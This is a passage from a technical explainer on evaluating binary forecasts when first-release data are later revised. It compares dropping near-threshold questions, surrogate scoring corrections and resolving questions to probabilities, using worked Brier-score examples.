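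An evaluator following the procedure would report that one answer in eight flipped and that the ranking does not hold. Even if the questions are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.041 on the first release and 0.048 on the mature value, so neither lead is larger than one standard error. The result is therefore a tie, which anyone who looked at only one of the first three rows would miss.

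### Leaving out doubtful questions

Some evaluators drop the outcomes they don't trust instead of scoring twice. The European hub removed forecasts from the week of any data point that a later release changed by more than 5%, and from the week after. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* applied the hub's list of anomalies to forecasts for 92 weeks, which removed an average of 13.2% of the case observations per country. The loss would be much larger with noisier data. In the US hospital forecasts that Bracher and Funk examined, a 5% limit on changes to the last data point would remove about 60% of the cases.

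Sherratt and colleagues accept that scoring against updated data is a valid alternative, and say it is unclear whether forecasters should have to allow for revisions. Dropping the revised weeks avoids that question, but it also removes many of the weeks when forecasters most needed to recognise that the data were incomplete.

With yes/no questions, an evaluator might drop those where the first release was close to the threshold, because revisions are most likely to flip their answers. Dropping them selects easy questions. Suppose forecasters' uncertainty about payroll growth has a standard deviation of 75,000 jobs, and the evaluator drops every question where the first release is within 50,000 of the threshold. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions whose threshold is at the middle forecast and 100 whose threshold is 150,000 below it.

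| | Threshold at the middle forecast | Threshold 150,000 below | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 97.7% | – |
| Questions kept | 50 | 91 | 142 |
| Kept questions that resolve yes | 50% | 99.6% | – |
| Average Brier score before dropping any | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.136 |
| Average Brier score afterwards | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.092 |

The rule drops half of the hard questions but only 9% of the easy ones. The skill score against a baseline of always answering 50% rises from 0.46 to 0.63, although the forecasts are the same. The rule also favours overconfidence, because on the easy questions that remain, a forecaster who says 99.6% now scores better than one who gives their true estimate of 97.7%.

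In the invented example, the rule would drop question 1, and probably others if the other series had similar limits. Without question 1, both forecasters average exactly 0.067 on the first release, so the rule would remove the question that accounts for the difference between their scores. It is better to keep the close questions and report their scores separately.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

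An evaluator can also keep every question and adjust the scores, using the correction described earlier for errors that are equally common in both directions. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a version for unequal errors, which suits a benchmark revision better because its flips all go one way. Let a be the chance that a true yes appears as no, and b the chance that a true no appears as yes. The corrected scores are

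- published yes: [(1 − b) S(yes) − a S(no)] / (1 − a − b)
- published no: [(1 − a) S(no) − b S(yes)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose first releases run high, so that a = 0 and b = 0.2. For a forecast of 70%, the score is 0.09 when the published answer is yes and (0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09)/0.8 = 0.59 when it is no. If the true answer is no, the forecaster gets 0.59 with probability 0.8 and 0.09 with probability 0.2, which averages to the correct 0.49.

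The correction works only on average. In the invented example, it would still give forecaster 1 a score of 0.09 on question 1, because the evaluator does not know which question will flip. It also uses the same error rates for every question, although flips are far more common near the threshold. An evaluator can estimate separate rates from past revisions, but needs a long history for each series.

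If nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen use one forecaster's answer as a noisy substitute for the truth and estimate its error rates from how often two or three forecasters agree. They also need to know whether yes or no is the more common true answer. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores came close to the participants' true Brier scores. The method assumes that forecasters make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for AI systems that read the same news and see the same market prices.

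Published uses of such corrections come mostly from other fields. Ferro applied them to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing.

### Resolving to a probability

Another option is to resolve a doubtful question to a probability instead of yes or no. If the evaluator believes the mature answer will be yes with probability q, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as with random flips. The forecaster closest to q therefore ranks highest.

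For question 1 of the invented example, the first release is 20,000 above the threshold. If revisions average zero and have a standard deviation of 64,000, the mature answer has about a 62% chance of being yes. The expected score is then 0.242 for forecaster 1 and 0.284 for forecaster 2. Scoring the other seven questions on their first-release answers gives averages of 0.089 and 0.094 over all eight. The evaluator therefore sees a near-tie on the day of the first release, months before the two complete sets of scores suggested the same.

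The weakness of this procedure is that its scores depend on the evaluator's model of revisions. If revisions average −30,000 instead of zero, as they roughly did for 2025, the probability falls to 44% and forecaster 2 is ahead, even though the forecasts haven't changed. Kuang's method for predicting revised inflation could supply such probabilities, but it has the same weakness.

Some published work already scores forecasts against a probability, as ForecastBench does for open platform questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes *proxy scoring rules*, which use an estimated probability in place of a missing answer. One recommended estimate is the crowd's average forecast, pushed further from 50%. Any rule based on the crowd or on a published model of revisions rewards forecasters who copy that source.

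An evaluator can also turn a probability back into a yes or no by drawing at random. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this to train language models. It treats a known number between 25% and 75% as the chance of yes and draws the answer, to imitate real forecasting, where a trainer sees only one outcome. For scoring, a random draw gives the same average as the probability but adds noise, so there is no reason to prefer it.

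A probability is most useful as a provisional answer. The evaluator can state the revision model in advance, publish a ranking on the day of the first release, and replace the probability with yes or no when the mature value arrives.
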